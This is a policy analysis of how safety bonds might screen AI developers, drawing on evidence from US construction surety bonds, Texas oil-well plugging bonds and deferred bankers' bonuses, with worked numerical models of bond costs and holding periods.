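A regulator that cannot judge AI developers could rely on a company that loses money when it judges them badly. The United States has used this approach for public buildings since 1894. A firm that wants to build a federal courthouse must first get a performance bond, which is a guarantee from a surety, usually a subsidiary of an insurance company, that the firm will do the work. Federal rules require these bonds for construction contracts above $150,000, according to NASBP (2024), a trade association for companies that sell them, and almost all the states have similar laws. The threshold did not rise in October 2025 because the law that adjusts such thresholds for inflation exempts performance bonds (Federal Register, 2025).

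### From premium to payout

The surety first examines the contractor's finances, experience, management and other current work. If satisfied, it charges a premium, generally 0.5% to 3% of the contract price, which the contractor adds to its bid. *Can the Private Sector Ensure the Public Interest?* (Giuffrida and Rovigatti, 2018) reports that the bond typically covers the full contract price. The US Treasury approves the sureties and limits the size of the bonds each may issue. Once work starts, the surety has a right to information about progress and payments, and the buyer and contractor need its consent to change the contract.

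Suppose a contractor agrees to build a school for $10m and stops work after the buyer has paid $6m. Shahinian and Kantar's *Bond, Contractual and Statutory Provisions and the General Agreement of Indemnity* describes the next steps under a common form of bond. The buyer warns the contractor and the surety that it is considering declaring a default. It then declares the default, ends the contract and agrees to put the unpaid $4m towards finishing the school. The surety can help the contractor finish, take over the job, find another builder, pay the buyer for its loss or deny the claim. If another builder charges $5.5m to finish, the surety owes the extra $1.5m.

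### Why the contractor still bears the loss

An insurer would bear this loss itself, but a surety issues a bond only if the contractor has signed an indemnity agreement, a promise to repay whatever the surety loses because of the bond. The owners of a closely held firm usually sign too, along with their spouses, since owners often put assets in a spouse's name. After paying $1.5m for the school, the surety can therefore pursue the firm's equipment and the owners' savings. It can also demand collateral before it pays, as soon as it believes that it may have to, according to Clark Hill's *Suretyship* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors.

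A surety treats a bond more like a loan than an insurance policy. It expects the contractor either to finish the work or to repay the surety, whereas an insurer expects losses and sets its premiums to cover them.

This difference matters for sorting. Take the safe and unsafe developers from the basic bond model, with a 1% and a 10% chance of causing a prompt, traceable harm. A surety now posts a one-year bond for each of them at a premium of 1 cent per dollar, and after a harm it recovers what it can from the developer:

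| Per dollar of bond | Developer can repay everything | Developer can repay a fifth | Developer can repay nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe developer's expected cost | 2 cents | 1.2 cents | 1 cent |
| Unsafe developer's expected cost | 11 cents | 3 cents | 1 cent |
| Cost ratio | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Surety's expected loss on the safe developer | none | 0.8 cents | 1 cent |
| Surety's expected loss on the unsafe developer | none | 8 cents | 10 cents |

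If both developers can repay the surety in full, a bond separates the safe developer from the unsafe one better than a cash deposit, which gave a cost ratio of 2.5, because neither has to lock up its money. The surety then needs to know only that they can repay. If they can repay only a fifth, the surety expects to lose 8 cents per dollar on the unsafe developer but collects only a 1-cent premium, so it has good reason to find out which developer is unsafe and either refuse it a bond or charge it much more. If they can repay nothing, the bond works like insurance, and only the surety's judgment can separate them.

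Banks offer a different guarantee, the letter of credit, which is common in European public contracts. The bank makes the contractor pledge assets to cover the guarantee, so it takes no risk and, as Giuffrida and Rovigatti point out, has no reason to check whether the contractor can do the work. Firms with few assets may not be able to get a letter of credit. A surety normally issues its bond without such a pledge, which helps sound firms that lack the collateral for a bank loan.

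GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed small construction firms about their experience in 1990–93, and about one in four of those seeking bonds had to provide collateral. The federal government helps small firms that cannot get bonds commercially by covering 80% to 90% of the surety's loss, according to the Congressional Research Service's *SBA Surety Bond Guarantee Program* (2021). This gives the surety less reason to be careful. With 90% of its loss covered, the surety in the middle column of the table would expect to lose only 0.8 cents on the unsafe developer. That is less than the premium, so it would profit from guaranteeing either developer.

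### What happened when some contracts no longer needed bonds

In October 2010, after a periodic review for inflation, the US federal government raised the threshold for compulsory bonds from $100,000 to $150,000, so construction contracts between those amounts no longer needed one. Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2022), in *Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement*, used this change to estimate the effect of bonds, with data on federal contracts from 2005 to 2015. The change is fairly close to an experiment because it did not depend on individual contractors' performance.

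Researchers found that bonds improved results by 10.5% as measured by delays and by 3.7% as measured by extra costs. After subtracting premiums, which the government pays through higher bids, they estimated savings of about 4% of the budget for federal construction projects and 16% for mid-size projects. The change they studied affected only small contracts, so it is less certain that bonds save as much on large projects such as bridges or hospitals.

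These figures measure the total effect of requiring a bond. Sureties might produce this effect by keeping weak contractors out (selection) or by making contractors work better once hired (monitoring). Giuffrida and Rovigatti describe their evidence on both mechanisms as suggestive.

Their 2018 working paper, which covers service contracts including construction, accounts for a second change. On the same day and at the same threshold, the government also dropped many of its own checks, such as formal bidding procedures and cost reports. Construction contracts in the affected range lost both the bonds and the checks, while other service contracts lost only the checks, because they had never needed bonds. Giuffrida and Rovigatti therefore measured how results for contracts in the affected range changed relative to those for larger contracts, separately for construction and for other services.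 Their estimate of the bonds' effect is the difference between these two changes.

Performance here means the planned time or cost divided by the actual one, so a job planned for 300 days that takes 400 scores 0.75. Dropping bonds worsened performance by 9% on time and 4.2% on cost, which is close to the later estimates. Without a bond, the 400-day job would take about 439 days. Dropping the government's checks improved performance by 7.2% on time and 5.3% on cost, and the gains came from contracting offices with poor records.

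The cost result is more reliable than the time result. When the working paper compares the affected contracts with smaller ones instead of larger ones, the effect on time shrinks by more than half and could easily be zero. It changes sign in a version that allows for the prices of building materials, though that estimate is imprecise. The effect on cost stays negative and about the same size in both checks. Both effects appear only when the analysis allows for differences between contracting offices.

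The evidence on selection comes from the firms that won construction contracts in the affected range. Of the 165 newcomers after the change, 15% (about 25 firms) had previously won only smaller contracts, compared with 5% around a comparison date in 2008 and 10% around one in 2012. Sureties may have been holding these firms back, but there were few of them, and a firm that moves up to larger contracts is not necessarily a bad builder.

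Mendoza Lopez's *Barriers to Entry For Women-and Minority-Owned Businesses in Government Contracting* (2024) interprets the same change differently. It finds that women- and minority-owned firms, especially small ones, participated more when they no longer needed bonds, so some of the newcomers may have been capable builders whom sureties had wrongly excluded. Mendoza Lopez's *Playing It Safe or Playing Favorites* (2026) argues for keeping bonds on large projects but reconsidering them on small ones. It adds that government contracting officers must already check that a contractor is responsible, so relying on sureties to do it too leaves nobody clearly accountable. A regulator that relied on sureties to vet AI developers could also leave accountability unclear.

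The working paper's findings on monitoring conflict. Dropping bonds had no clear effect on how often the parties amended their contracts. Among amended contracts, average delays rose by about 74 days, while average extra costs fell by about $68,000. The Federal Highway Administration (2014) interviewed five state transportation departments, and none knew of a surety that had become involved in a project before the state asked it to. This makes selection look more important than monitoring, although a surety could pressure a contractor without the buyer's knowledge.

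The agency also doubted that bonds were worth their price on highway projects. At the average default rate of the states it surveyed (0.46%), bonds cost more than they saved on projects of every size. At the highest rate in any of those states (0.69%), they paid for themselves on projects above about $10m. But this calculation counts only what a bond saves after a default. If sureties turn away contractors that would have defaulted, as Giuffrida and Rovigatti argue, the default rate is low partly because of the bonds.

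Contractors told the agency that where a bond is the only test, marginal firms have an unfair advantage over well-qualified ones. This may be because premiums range from 0.5% to 3% of the price, so they differ by at most 2.5% of the price between contractors, and a firm that cuts corners can underbid its rivals by more than that. A surety therefore protects the buyer mainly by refusing bad contractors, and does much less to distinguish adequate contractors from excellent ones.

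### Who decides that a contractor has failed

A missed loan payment is easy to verify, but people can disagree about whether a contractor has defaulted. ENR's *Carefully Consider a Surety's Indemnity Agreement* gives the example of a buyer who blames the contractor for defective work, while the contractor blames the buyer's designs. The buyer declares the default, even though it is a party to the dispute. Krebs, in *Investigation and Management of Claims*, describes a surety that arrives late, knows little about the project and hears each side accuse the other. Some buyers write to the surety only to put pressure on the contractor. If the surety reacts too aggressively before the buyer has properly ended the contract, the contractor may sue it for interfering.

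The usual terms limit what a buyer can gain from a false claim. The buyer must document its case, and it can lose its rights under the bond if it skips a required step. It must also put the unpaid part of the contract price toward finishing the work, and it recovers only the extra cost. A fixed payout would make false claims more tempting. In some states, bid bonds, which guarantee that a winning bidder will sign the contract, pay the buyer a set sum regardless of its loss. Buyers can also change the terms of a bond, and Shahinian and Kantar mention versions that require the surety to do the work first and dispute the default afterwards.

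A surety is likely to fight a claim harder when the contractor cannot repay it. Most indemnity agreements make the contractor repay any claim that the surety settled in good faith, even if the contractor turns out not to have been liable. The surety therefore loses little by paying a false claim against a rich contractor, but if the contractor is bankrupt, the surety bears the loss itself and has a motive to resist even a valid claim. Courts have held that the expense, delay and risk of loss are enough to deter sureties from paying claims they do not owe, but this argument is weakest when the contractor can easily repay. Under a typical agreement, the contractor must deposit enough to cover a possible defeat before it can insist that the surety fight a claim.

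Buyers may also claim too little. Italian public buyers can deduct between 0.03% and 0.1% of the price for each day of delay, up to 10% in total, and the contractor can challenge the deduction in court. Suppose a contractor delivers a €1m project 60 days late and the buyer deducts €60,000. If a court would wrongly side with the contractor 30% of the time, the buyer would keep €42,000 on average by defending the case, so it will give in if defending costs more than that. A contractor that expects the buyer to give in has little reason to finish on time.

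*Court Efficiency and Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Moretti and colleagues, 2015) sets out this reasoning and tests it on Italian public works from 2000 to 2006. Delays were longer where civil trials took longer, especially on valuable contracts. Larger suppliers also won more of the contracts in those places, perhaps because they have their own lawyers. Slow courts lower the chance that a contractor pays for its failure, which is q in the bond model.

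Good contractors pay for both false claims and sureties' resistance to valid ones. The risk of a false claim raises the cost of a bond proportionally more for them than for bad contractors, as the risk of wrongful forfeit did for safe developers in the bond model. When sureties resist valid claims, the buyer gets less protection for the premium included in the price, and the legal costs are likely to raise premiums for all contractors.

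### What a surety for AI developers would need

Sureties would find it easier to judge AI developers if they had a record of past failures. At a default rate of 0.46%, 10,000 highway contracts produce 46 defaults, but catastrophes caused by AI are far too rare to provide a similar record. If each of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded had a 1% annual chance of causing one, the group would produce about one every eleven years. A surety would have to estimate the risk from smaller incidents and from what it could learn inside the company. The estimate would be rough, because even developers cannot reliably quantify their models' safety. The surety could at least require access to internal records as a condition of the bond, whereas METR had to work with what Anthropic agreed to share.

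The Future of Life Institute's model bill makes some progress on defining failure by counting deaths, injuries and dollars of damage, which a court could verify. A court would find it harder to establish which developer's system caused them. A builder's contract sets out what to build, at what price and by when, and sureties have been wary of jobs without that detail. According to guidance from National Academies Press, sureties are used to seeing a finished design before they guarantee the work, and may hesitate when one firm both designs and builds. A developer training a new AI model cannot show them anything like a finished design.

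Narrower promises would be easier to guarantee, as they are for insurers of AI products. A developer could post a bond that it loses if it switches off its monitoring, turns inspectors away or fails to withdraw a model when ordered to. An inspector could check each of these quickly. The bond would show that the developer expects to keep its promises, but the developer could keep them all and still release a dangerous model.

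The time limit is the easiest requirement to meet, at least for models that a developer runs on its own computers. Many of the federal service contracts in Giuffrida and Rovigatti's data lasted about a year, and a regulator could likewise license a model for a year and require a bond against harm during that year. Harm that appeared later would fall outside the bond, a problem sureties already know from oil wells. If a developer has published a model for anyone to download, withdrawing it would not end the risk.

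Even then, the bond might be too large for the market. In the basic example, it had to exceed $1 billion to drive out the unsafe developer. An older National Academies Press report mentions a surety that would not go above $250m for a single bond, although executives thought a $1 billion bond could probably be obtained with the right partners. A surety would also want someone to repay it for any claim it paid. The founders of a start-up could sign an indemnity agreement, but the shareholders of a large listed company would not, and the company itself might be bankrupt after a catastrophe.

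## Clean-up bonds for Texas oil and gas wells

An oil company collects the income from a well before it has to clean up the site. In construction, by contrast, a buyer notices at once if the builder walks off the job, and usually still holds part of the price. Once an oil well stops producing, its operator must plug it, which means removing the old equipment and sealing the hole at several depths so that nothing leaks into groundwater or the air. By then, the company that profited from the well may have sold it, gone bankrupt or vanished. An unplugged well without a solvent, traceable operator is called an orphan well, and it generally stays unplugged unless the government pays.

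In 2002, Texas began requiring a bond from every operator. It phased firms in month by month, which makes the bond's effects unusually easy to measure.

### Firms with too little to lose

The economic theory behind such bonds comes from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that makes it liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes it liable for $30,000, because it cannot lose more than it has.

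Suppose there is a 10% chance that a well will leak and do $100,000 of damage. A better seal costs $1,000 and cuts the chance to 6%. Regular inspections cost another $2,000 and cut it to 3%. Both are worth the money, because the seal prevents $4,000 of expected damage and the inspections a further $3,000. But a firm with $30,000 can lose no more than that, so the seal saves it an expected $1,200 and the inspections only $900. It buys the seal and not the inspections. A firm with $20,000 would buy neither, and only a firm with more than about $67,000 would buy both. Shavell proves more generally that the poorest firms take no care and that, above a certain level of assets, care rises with wealth.

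The gap narrows if the firm is liable only when it has been negligent. A firm that takes both precautions then owes nothing after a leak, and the firm in the example will take both once it has about $33,000. This rule requires a court that can tell which precautions the firm took.

Judgment-proof firms also have little reason to buy insurance. If the firm with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. If a law requires the firm to buy cover, it will take proper care only if the insurer can observe its precautions and set the premium to match. Otherwise, cover may make the firm more careless. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such laws may shut out firms that have few assets but do worthwhile work.

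Plugging a well is a certain cost rather than a risk, so the operator simply compares that cost with what it would lose by walking away, which is the bond plus any other assets the state could seize and any income it could block. A company with thousands of productive wells could lose its licence to run them, so it will probably plug an old well with or without a bond, but a firm on its last well has almost nothing to lose except the bond.

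### What happened when every operator needed a bond

The Texas legislature passed the law in June 2001, ten years after a partial bond requirement took effect. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in the state, applied the new rule to each firm when it renewed its annual licence, starting in March 2002 and reaching the last firms in February 2003.

The size of the bond depends on how many wells the firm operates. An operator with fewer than ten wells must post $25,000, according to *Texas Oil and Gas Operations Blanket Performance Bond*, a page from a company that sells the bonds. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that an operator with 100 or more must post $250,000. Even the smaller sum is large for many operators. Before the rule, a fifth of Texas producers had yearly revenue below about $27,000 in 2010 dollars.

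Few of these firms would hand over that much cash, but they could pay an insurer to guarantee it. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set the premium according to a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. Small firms with poor records therefore faced the highest premiums.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured what followed. The Commission had assigned the renewal months long before, and firms could not change them. Firms with different months were alike in size, so a firm due in March could be compared with one due in October that faced the same oil price but did not yet need a bond. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* gives the share of firms that left the industry each year, with years running from March to February:

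| Year | Smallest fifth of firms | Second fifth | Middle fifth | Fourth fifth | Largest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 10.0% | 8.4% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| 2001 | 16.5% | 9.9% | 8.2% | 6.4% | 7.0% |
| 2002 (bond phased in) | 28.3% | 22.1% | 13.5% | 9.2% | 7.1% |
| 2003 | 8.4% | 6.6% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 4.3% |

Across all firms, the bond raised the exit rate by five to seven percentage points, from a base of about 10%. A comparison with Louisiana producers gives a similar estimate, 7.5 points, so a national shock is an unlikely explanation.

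Oil and gas output fell by about 5% among the smallest four fifths of firms once the bond applied. Renewing a licence had no measurable effect on output in the three years before the phase-in or the three years after it. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The rest came from high-cost wells, where the harm to society may have exceeded the benefit.

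Orphan wells became much rarer. Before the rule, small firms that left the industry abandoned about nine wells for every 100 leases they had operated, and afterwards about three. (A lease is the right to produce from a piece of land, and may include several wells.) The total fell from about 16 wells a month to about three. Larger firms had abandoned few wells before the rule, and their rate did not clearly change.

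These counts come from a 2014 list that omits some orphan wells the state had already plugged. The state had more time to plug the older ones, so the list probably omits more of them and understates the improvement.

Boomhower also counted breaches of two rules, which require firms to protect water during drilling and production and to plug inactive wells promptly. Breaches per lease fell by about a third among the smallest 80% of firms and by a quarter overall. Blowouts, in which a crew loses control of a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% after allowing for the trend in Louisiana. Many blowout records do not reliably identify the operator, so it is unclear whether small firms were responsible for the improvement. Texas changed other oil and gas rules in 2001 and 2002, but those changes were mostly procedural and seem unlikely to explain such large falls.

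### Bad operators leaving, or operators behaving better?

The American Economic Association reports that violations fell partly because practices improved and partly because the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. Their departure is the kind of sorting a safety bond is meant to produce.

The fall in orphan wells shows up among firms that left from March 2003 onwards, all of which had already renewed under the new rule. That looks like better conduct, since these firms now had a bond to lose. But it could also be sorting, if the firms most likely to abandon wells refused to post the bond and left a year earlier. It is hard to say how much each contributed.

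A rough calculation suggests that sorting alone could explain why the share of departing firms that left any orphan wells fell from 7.9% to about 3.2%. About 16% of firms departed in the three years after the phase-in, so the fall is equivalent to only about 0.75% of all firms. The bond requirement itself drove out 5% to 7% of firms. If one in eight of those would otherwise have abandoned wells during the next three years, their earlier exit would explain the whole fall.

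Sorting helps only if the departing firms do not abandon their wells, and many seem to have sold them instead. Transfers clustered in the month of a firm's renewal and the two months before it. During the phase-in, 15.6% of leases held by the smallest 60% of firms changed operator, compared with 9.0% in neighbouring years. Among their better leases, the rate rose from 3.9% to 12.8%.

The clearest evidence that firms improved their conduct is the timing of the incentive. A firm that wanted an affordable bond in 2002 had a reason to improve its record as soon as the law passed in 2001, and Boomhower measures the fall in violations from that date. But some of the worst firms may also have left early, since exits among the smallest fifth of firms had already risen in the year before the phase-in.

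Insurers in Texas, unlike a surety for AI developers, had many past failures to go by. The Railroad Commission of Texas estimates that operators properly plug about 86% of wells, so roughly one in seven is a failure. The regulator also knows where each well is and who last held the licence for it, so the chance of tracing a failure (q in the bond model) is high.

### Selling the well before the bill arrives

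A company can avoid the cost of plugging a well by selling it to a firm that will never plug it. Suppose an old well will earn another $30,000 and then cost $50,000 to plug. A large company that expects to plug the well loses $20,000 by keeping it. A thinly funded operator that expects to walk away values it at $30,000. If this buyer already has 100 wells, it has posted the maximum bond and doesn't have to add to it for the 101st. Together, the two firms gain $50,000 from the sale, which is the plugging cost they have shifted to the public. The large company could even pay the buyer to take the well.

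In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) looked for this pattern in records of hundreds of thousands of wells. The data cover California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Excluding large corporate mergers and reorganisations within a company, 8% of wells changed operator in a typical year, or about one sale per well every 13 years.

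Wells with less future revenue were sold more often, and those outside the most valuable quarter tended to go to buyers smaller than the sellers. Five years after a sale, the new operators of non-producing wells were five percentage points less likely to have plugged them than operators that had kept theirs. The gap was wider when the buyer was small. Compared with large firms that kept their wells, small firms that bought from large ones were about nine points less likely to have plugged theirs, small firms that bought from other small ones about 13 points, and small firms that kept their own wells about four points.

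Some of these sales have an innocent explanation. Small operators may be better at running old wells cheaply, and wells sold to them do stay in production longer, although they produce less. Sellers also choose which wells to sell, and may get rid of those that any owner would be slow to plug. The researchers allowed for each well's age, depth and past production, and looked separately at sales that followed large mergers. In an interview for Resources Radio's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, Armitage said that the analysis does not perfectly isolate the effect of a sale but the evidence consistently points the same way.

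A bond due at the time of sale would discourage the harmful transfers and leave most of the useful ones. If the buyer in the example had to post $50,000 for this well, it would expect to lose $20,000, just as the seller would, and neither side would gain from the sale. If a buyer could run the well for $10,000 less than the seller, the seller would still benefit from paying that buyer to take it. Armitage told Resources Radio that several states are exploring such a rule. The Texas phase-in had a similar effect for a year, pushing wells towards larger firms instead of smaller ones.

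Boomhower notes that a firm could also, in principle, escape liability by pledging everything it owns to a lender, leaving nothing for accident victims to claim. Texas blocks this by putting the state's claim for clean-up costs ahead of those of secured lenders. Operators have found it easier to put off clean-up, because they don't have to plug a well or lose their bond while the well stays officially inactive. The Railroad Commission of Texas' *2025 Oilfield Cleanup Program Annual Report* (2025) counted 156,531 inactive wells among the 435,063 it tracked, though most of them complied with its rules. McEwen's *Texas Bill Sets 15-year Limit for Inactive Oil and Gas Wells* (2025) reported that the legislature passed a bill in May 2025 that would for the first time limit how long a well can stay inactive.

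### Bonds far below the cost of plugging

For a firm with 100 wells, the Texas bond comes to $2,500 a well. The Texas Observer put the cost of plugging and cleaning up a typical abandoned well at $20,000 to $40,000. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds fell short of the average plugging cost in 11 of the 13 states it examined.

The flat rates also put the most pressure on the smallest operators. A firm with one well has $25,000 at stake, a firm with nine has about $2,800 per well, and a firm with 1,000 has $250 per well. This may be why the 2002 rule markedly affected tiny firms but did not solve the problem. A mid-sized operator that is running out of money can abandon hundreds of wells and lose only one bond.

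Texas had more than 12,000 orphan wells in April 2026, 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*. Only some are on the state's list for plugging at public expense. IEEFA's *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* reports that this list reached a record 3,632 wells in March 2026, compared with an average of about 1,160 between 1993 and 2002. The wells are also getting deeper and more expensive to plug, while a bond fixed in dollars stays the same. By July 2026, the state had plugged 13.8% of known orphan wells that fiscal year, against a goal of 17.5%, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Monthly State Managed Plugging Activities* (2026).

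Plugging costs are only part of the harm. Boomhower estimates the total damage from one orphan well at about $120,000, nearly all of it from the risk to groundwater, though this depends on many strong assumptions.

### When environmental bonds should work

In *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991) drew on research into bonds that workers might post against shirking. They identified three obstacles to environmental bonds: moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions. A bond should therefore work best when each side can check that the other has kept its word, the firm can raise the money, and the law lets the regulator demand a large enough bond and collect it.

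The main strength of the Texas bonds is that compliance is easy to check. An inspector can see whether an operator has plugged a well, so there is little to dispute. Contamination is much harder to establish. Investigators confirmed only 24 cases of groundwater pollution from Texas orphan wells between 1993 and 2002, and Boomhower treats this as a minimum because some pollution goes undetected. The bond works as well as it does because it is triggered by a failure to plug the well and doesn't require proof that the well contaminated groundwater.

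The exits in 2002 suggest that the smallest firms have trouble raising the money. The legal side is a bigger weakness, because the required amounts are too low and regulators can be reluctant to enforce the rules. Armitage described a continuing concern that a company under too much pressure will declare bankruptcy and leave the state with all its wells. In neighbouring New Mexico, regulators have rarely pursued forfeited bonds and have collected negligible revenue from them.

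### The case against larger bonds

That account of New Mexico comes from Arscott (2025), *Direct Testimony of Robert Arscott, Ph.D*, which argued on behalf of the state's independent oil producers against a proposal to raise bonds to $150,000 for every inactive or barely productive well. The testimony quotes Boomhower's own warning that underwriting costs push the price of a bond above the insurer's expected loss, which can exclude firms that would otherwise operate profitably.

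Some operators cannot get a guarantee and must deposit cash. At a 10% cost of capital, a $150,000 deposit costs $15,000 a year, minus any interest it earns. That is about the total running cost of the cheapest gas wells that operators described to Arscott. The operator must also pay to plug the well before the state returns the deposit. If the bond makes an old well unprofitable, the operator will plug it early and leave usable oil or gas in the ground.

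The New Mexico proposal also had a sharp threshold. Once more than 15% of a firm's wells were inactive or barely productive, the firm would need a $150,000 bond for every well it had. A firm with ten wells, one of them inactive, would need bonds of $400,000. If a second well became inactive, the requirement would jump to $1.5m, although the other eight would be as safe as before.

Arscott also argues that a bond below the cost of plugging can be the right size, because an operator that abandons a well risks its reputation, permits and future profits as well as the bond. Operators in New Mexico have done about 95% of the plugging there themselves. The argument is a good reason not to demand large bonds from large companies, but it applies poorly to firms with no future profits to lose, which are the most likely to abandon their wells.

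The Texas figures give some support to the worry that bonds drive out sound firms. Before 2002, 92% of departing firms left no orphan wells. Even if one in eight of the firms that the bond drove out would have abandoned wells over the next three years, the other seven would not have. Whether excluding them was a mistake depends on why their bonds were expensive. Armitage told Resources Radio that a high price works as intended when it reflects a real risk of bankruptcy. If the price is high because the insurer cannot tell a sound small firm from a shaky one, that is a real drawback of the policy, and nobody yet knows how common it is.

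### Moving a model to a company with nothing to lose

An AI developer could escape a safety bond the way oil companies escape theirs. It could sell an ageing model, or the right to run it, to a company with few assets in return for a share of the income. If the model later caused serious harm, the buyer would go bankrupt and the developer would keep its assets and its bond. A developer could also set up a separate subsidiary for each model from the start. Developers would be most tempted to do this with models that earn little but remain dangerous, much like wells near the end of their lives.

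A flat bond covering all of a company's models would encourage such transfers, because a buyer that had already posted one could take on more models without posting more money. The regulator could instead require a separate bond for each model and keep the seller's money until the buyer had posted the same amount. A guarantor would then have to assess the buyer before the sale, and a capable buyer could still take on the model.

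However, AI models are harder to track than wells. An oil company that sells a well no longer has it, but a developer can sell a copy of a model and keep running its own, so investigators would have to establish whose copy caused the harm. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, thousands of users receive it at once, and there is no buyer to post a replacement bond. The regulator would have to hold the developer's bond for as long as anyone might use a copy, so it could not set a date for returning it.

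## Bankers' bonuses held back for years

Bank regulators face a milder version of this timing problem. A banker can approve a bad loan or sell customers an unsuitable product, and collect a bonus years before anyone notices the damage. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, issued principles for bankers' pay. Many countries now make banks delay part of each bonus. The banker can lose the delayed part if large losses or misconduct come to light before it is paid, so it works much like a bond that the employer holds.

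### Withholding pay and reclaiming it

A bank can take away a bonus in two ways. Malus means reducing or cancelling a bonus that the bank has awarded but not yet paid. Clawback means demanding the return of a bonus it has already paid. Malus is easier to enforce because the bank still has the money. Clawback has no carrying cost because the banker can use the money in the meantime, but the bank may have to pursue someone who has already spent it.

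The UK's first rules made banks defer part of their bonuses for at least three years. Its bank regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), then lengthened the period for bonuses earned from 2016. Under their *Strengthening the alignment of risk and reward* (2015), senior managers had to wait seven years for the full deferred amount and received none of it before the third year. Managers who supervised risk-taking at PRA-regulated firms had to wait five years. Banks could reclaim bonuses for seven years after awarding them. For senior managers, this rose to ten years if an investigation was still open, so that a slow investigation would not use up the time for reclaiming the money.

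In October 2025, the regulators cut the minimum wait to four years for everyone covered by the rules and let banks release senior managers' bonuses gradually from the start. Under the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025), a bank must defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of the rest, which comes to £468,000 of a £1m bonus. The clawback period is still five years, or seven for senior managers, according to *Bankers bonuses the final rules*, a note by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

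Banks had complained that the seven-year wait made it hard to recruit senior staff. The PRA had also found that about 70% of the bad outcomes it studied came to light within four years of the decision that caused them, but fewer than half within three. The PRA and FCA's *CP16/24* (2024) calls these findings indicative, because staff had to make assumptions to match up large firms' reports from 2018 to 2022. The data also omit problems that nobody has found yet, so they probably understate the delays. Between 2011 and 2017, for example, firms faced fines and compensation claims over payment protection insurance for activities under way at least a decade earlier.

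### How long to hold a bond when harm appears late

In the basic bond model, q was the same however long the regulator held the bond. Suppose instead that no harm shows for two years, after which hidden harms surface at a rate of 0.5 a year. The share revealed by year T is then

F(T) = 1 - exp(-0.5(T - 2)).

This gives 39% after three years and 63% after four, roughly the pattern that the PRA found in banks. A dollar of bond now costs developer i

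p_i q F(T) + kT.

As before, let p_S be 1%, p_U be 10%, k be 5% a year and q be 1, meaning that investigators trace every harm that surfaces.

| Years held | Share of harms revealed | Safe developer's cost per dollar | Unsafe developer's cost per dollar | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 10.0 cents | 10.0 cents | 1.00 |
| 3 | 39% | 15.4 cents | 18.9 cents | 1.23 |
| 4.3 | 68% | 22.2 cents | 28.3 cents | 1.28 |
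| 7 | 92% | 35.9 cents | 44.2 cents | 1.23 |
| 10 | 98% | 51.0 cents | 59.8 cents | 1.17 |

If the regulator returns the bond after two years, both developers pay the same carrying cost and neither can lose the deposit, so the bond doesn't distinguish the safe developer from the unsafe one. Over the next two years or so, many harms surface, and the unsafe developer's cost rises above the safe developer's. After that, few harms remain to be found, so the unsafe developer's extra cost hardly grows, but each additional year still costs both developers another 5 cents per dollar.

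The ratio is highest when F(T)/T is highest, which is when the most harm surfaces per year of holding. The best holding period therefore depends only on how quickly harm surfaces, while the carrying cost determines how well a bond held that long separates safe developers from unsafe ones. The same holding period also leaves the most room for differences in developers' funding costs. At 4.3 years, the bond costs the unsafe developer more unless that developer can raise money at least 1.4 percentage points a year more cheaply than the safe one. At ten years, a gap of 0.9 points is enough to make the bond cheaper for the unsafe developer.

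A regulator that is unsure of the best release date should err toward releasing the bond late. Releasing it two years before the peak lowers the ratio to about 1.11, while releasing it two years after lowers it only to about 1.25. This matters for AI because regulators have no record of delays, like the one the PRA collected, to help them estimate the best date.

In the earlier example, permission to operate was worth 1.5 times as much to the unsafe developer as to the safe one, so a compulsory bond needed a cost ratio above 1.5. With this delay in discovery, even the best holding period gives a ratio above 1.5 only if the carrying cost is below about 2.7% a year.

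Gradual release weakens the bond further. If the regulator returned a quarter of it at the end of each of the first four years, the developer would have half the money back before any harm could show, and the ratio would be about 1.18. Under the UK's old schedule for senior managers, with equal payments from the third year to the seventh, the ratio would be about 1.25. In this example, the 2025 reform makes bonuses a poorer test, though it may have made them more attractive.

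Clawback can help because it extends the threat of loss without tying up more money. Suppose the regulator returns the bond after four years but can reclaim it for three more, and succeeds half the time. The ratio rises to about 1.34, which is better than with any holding period alone. If the unsafe developer is bankrupt by then, the right to reclaim the bond adds nothing, as with oil companies that no longer exist when their wells have to be plugged.

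### Paying for better information

The example concerns hidden type, because each developer's risk is fixed before it posts the bond. Bonus rules mainly address hidden conduct, since they are meant to make a manager take care after accepting the job.

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, worked out when an employer should pay someone whose conduct has delayed effects. The employer learns more by waiting, but the employee wants a larger sum to make up for the delay. If the employee is indifferent to risk and cannot be made to pay the employer, the best contract pays only for the record that is the strongest evidence of good conduct. For a loan officer, that might be a portfolio with no defaults.

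The 2019 working-paper version measures how informative a clean record is by comparing how often careful and careless employees would have one. In this case, informativeness at date t is

I(t) = 1 - (careless employee's chance of a clean record)/(careful employee's chance).

I(t) is zero when both are equally likely to have a clean record, and it never falls over time, because the employer can always ignore new information. If the job is attractive enough that the employee would take it anyway, the employer should wait to pay the bonus until I(t)'s percentage growth rate equals the cost of the employee's impatience, which is the gap between the employee's discount rate and the employer's.

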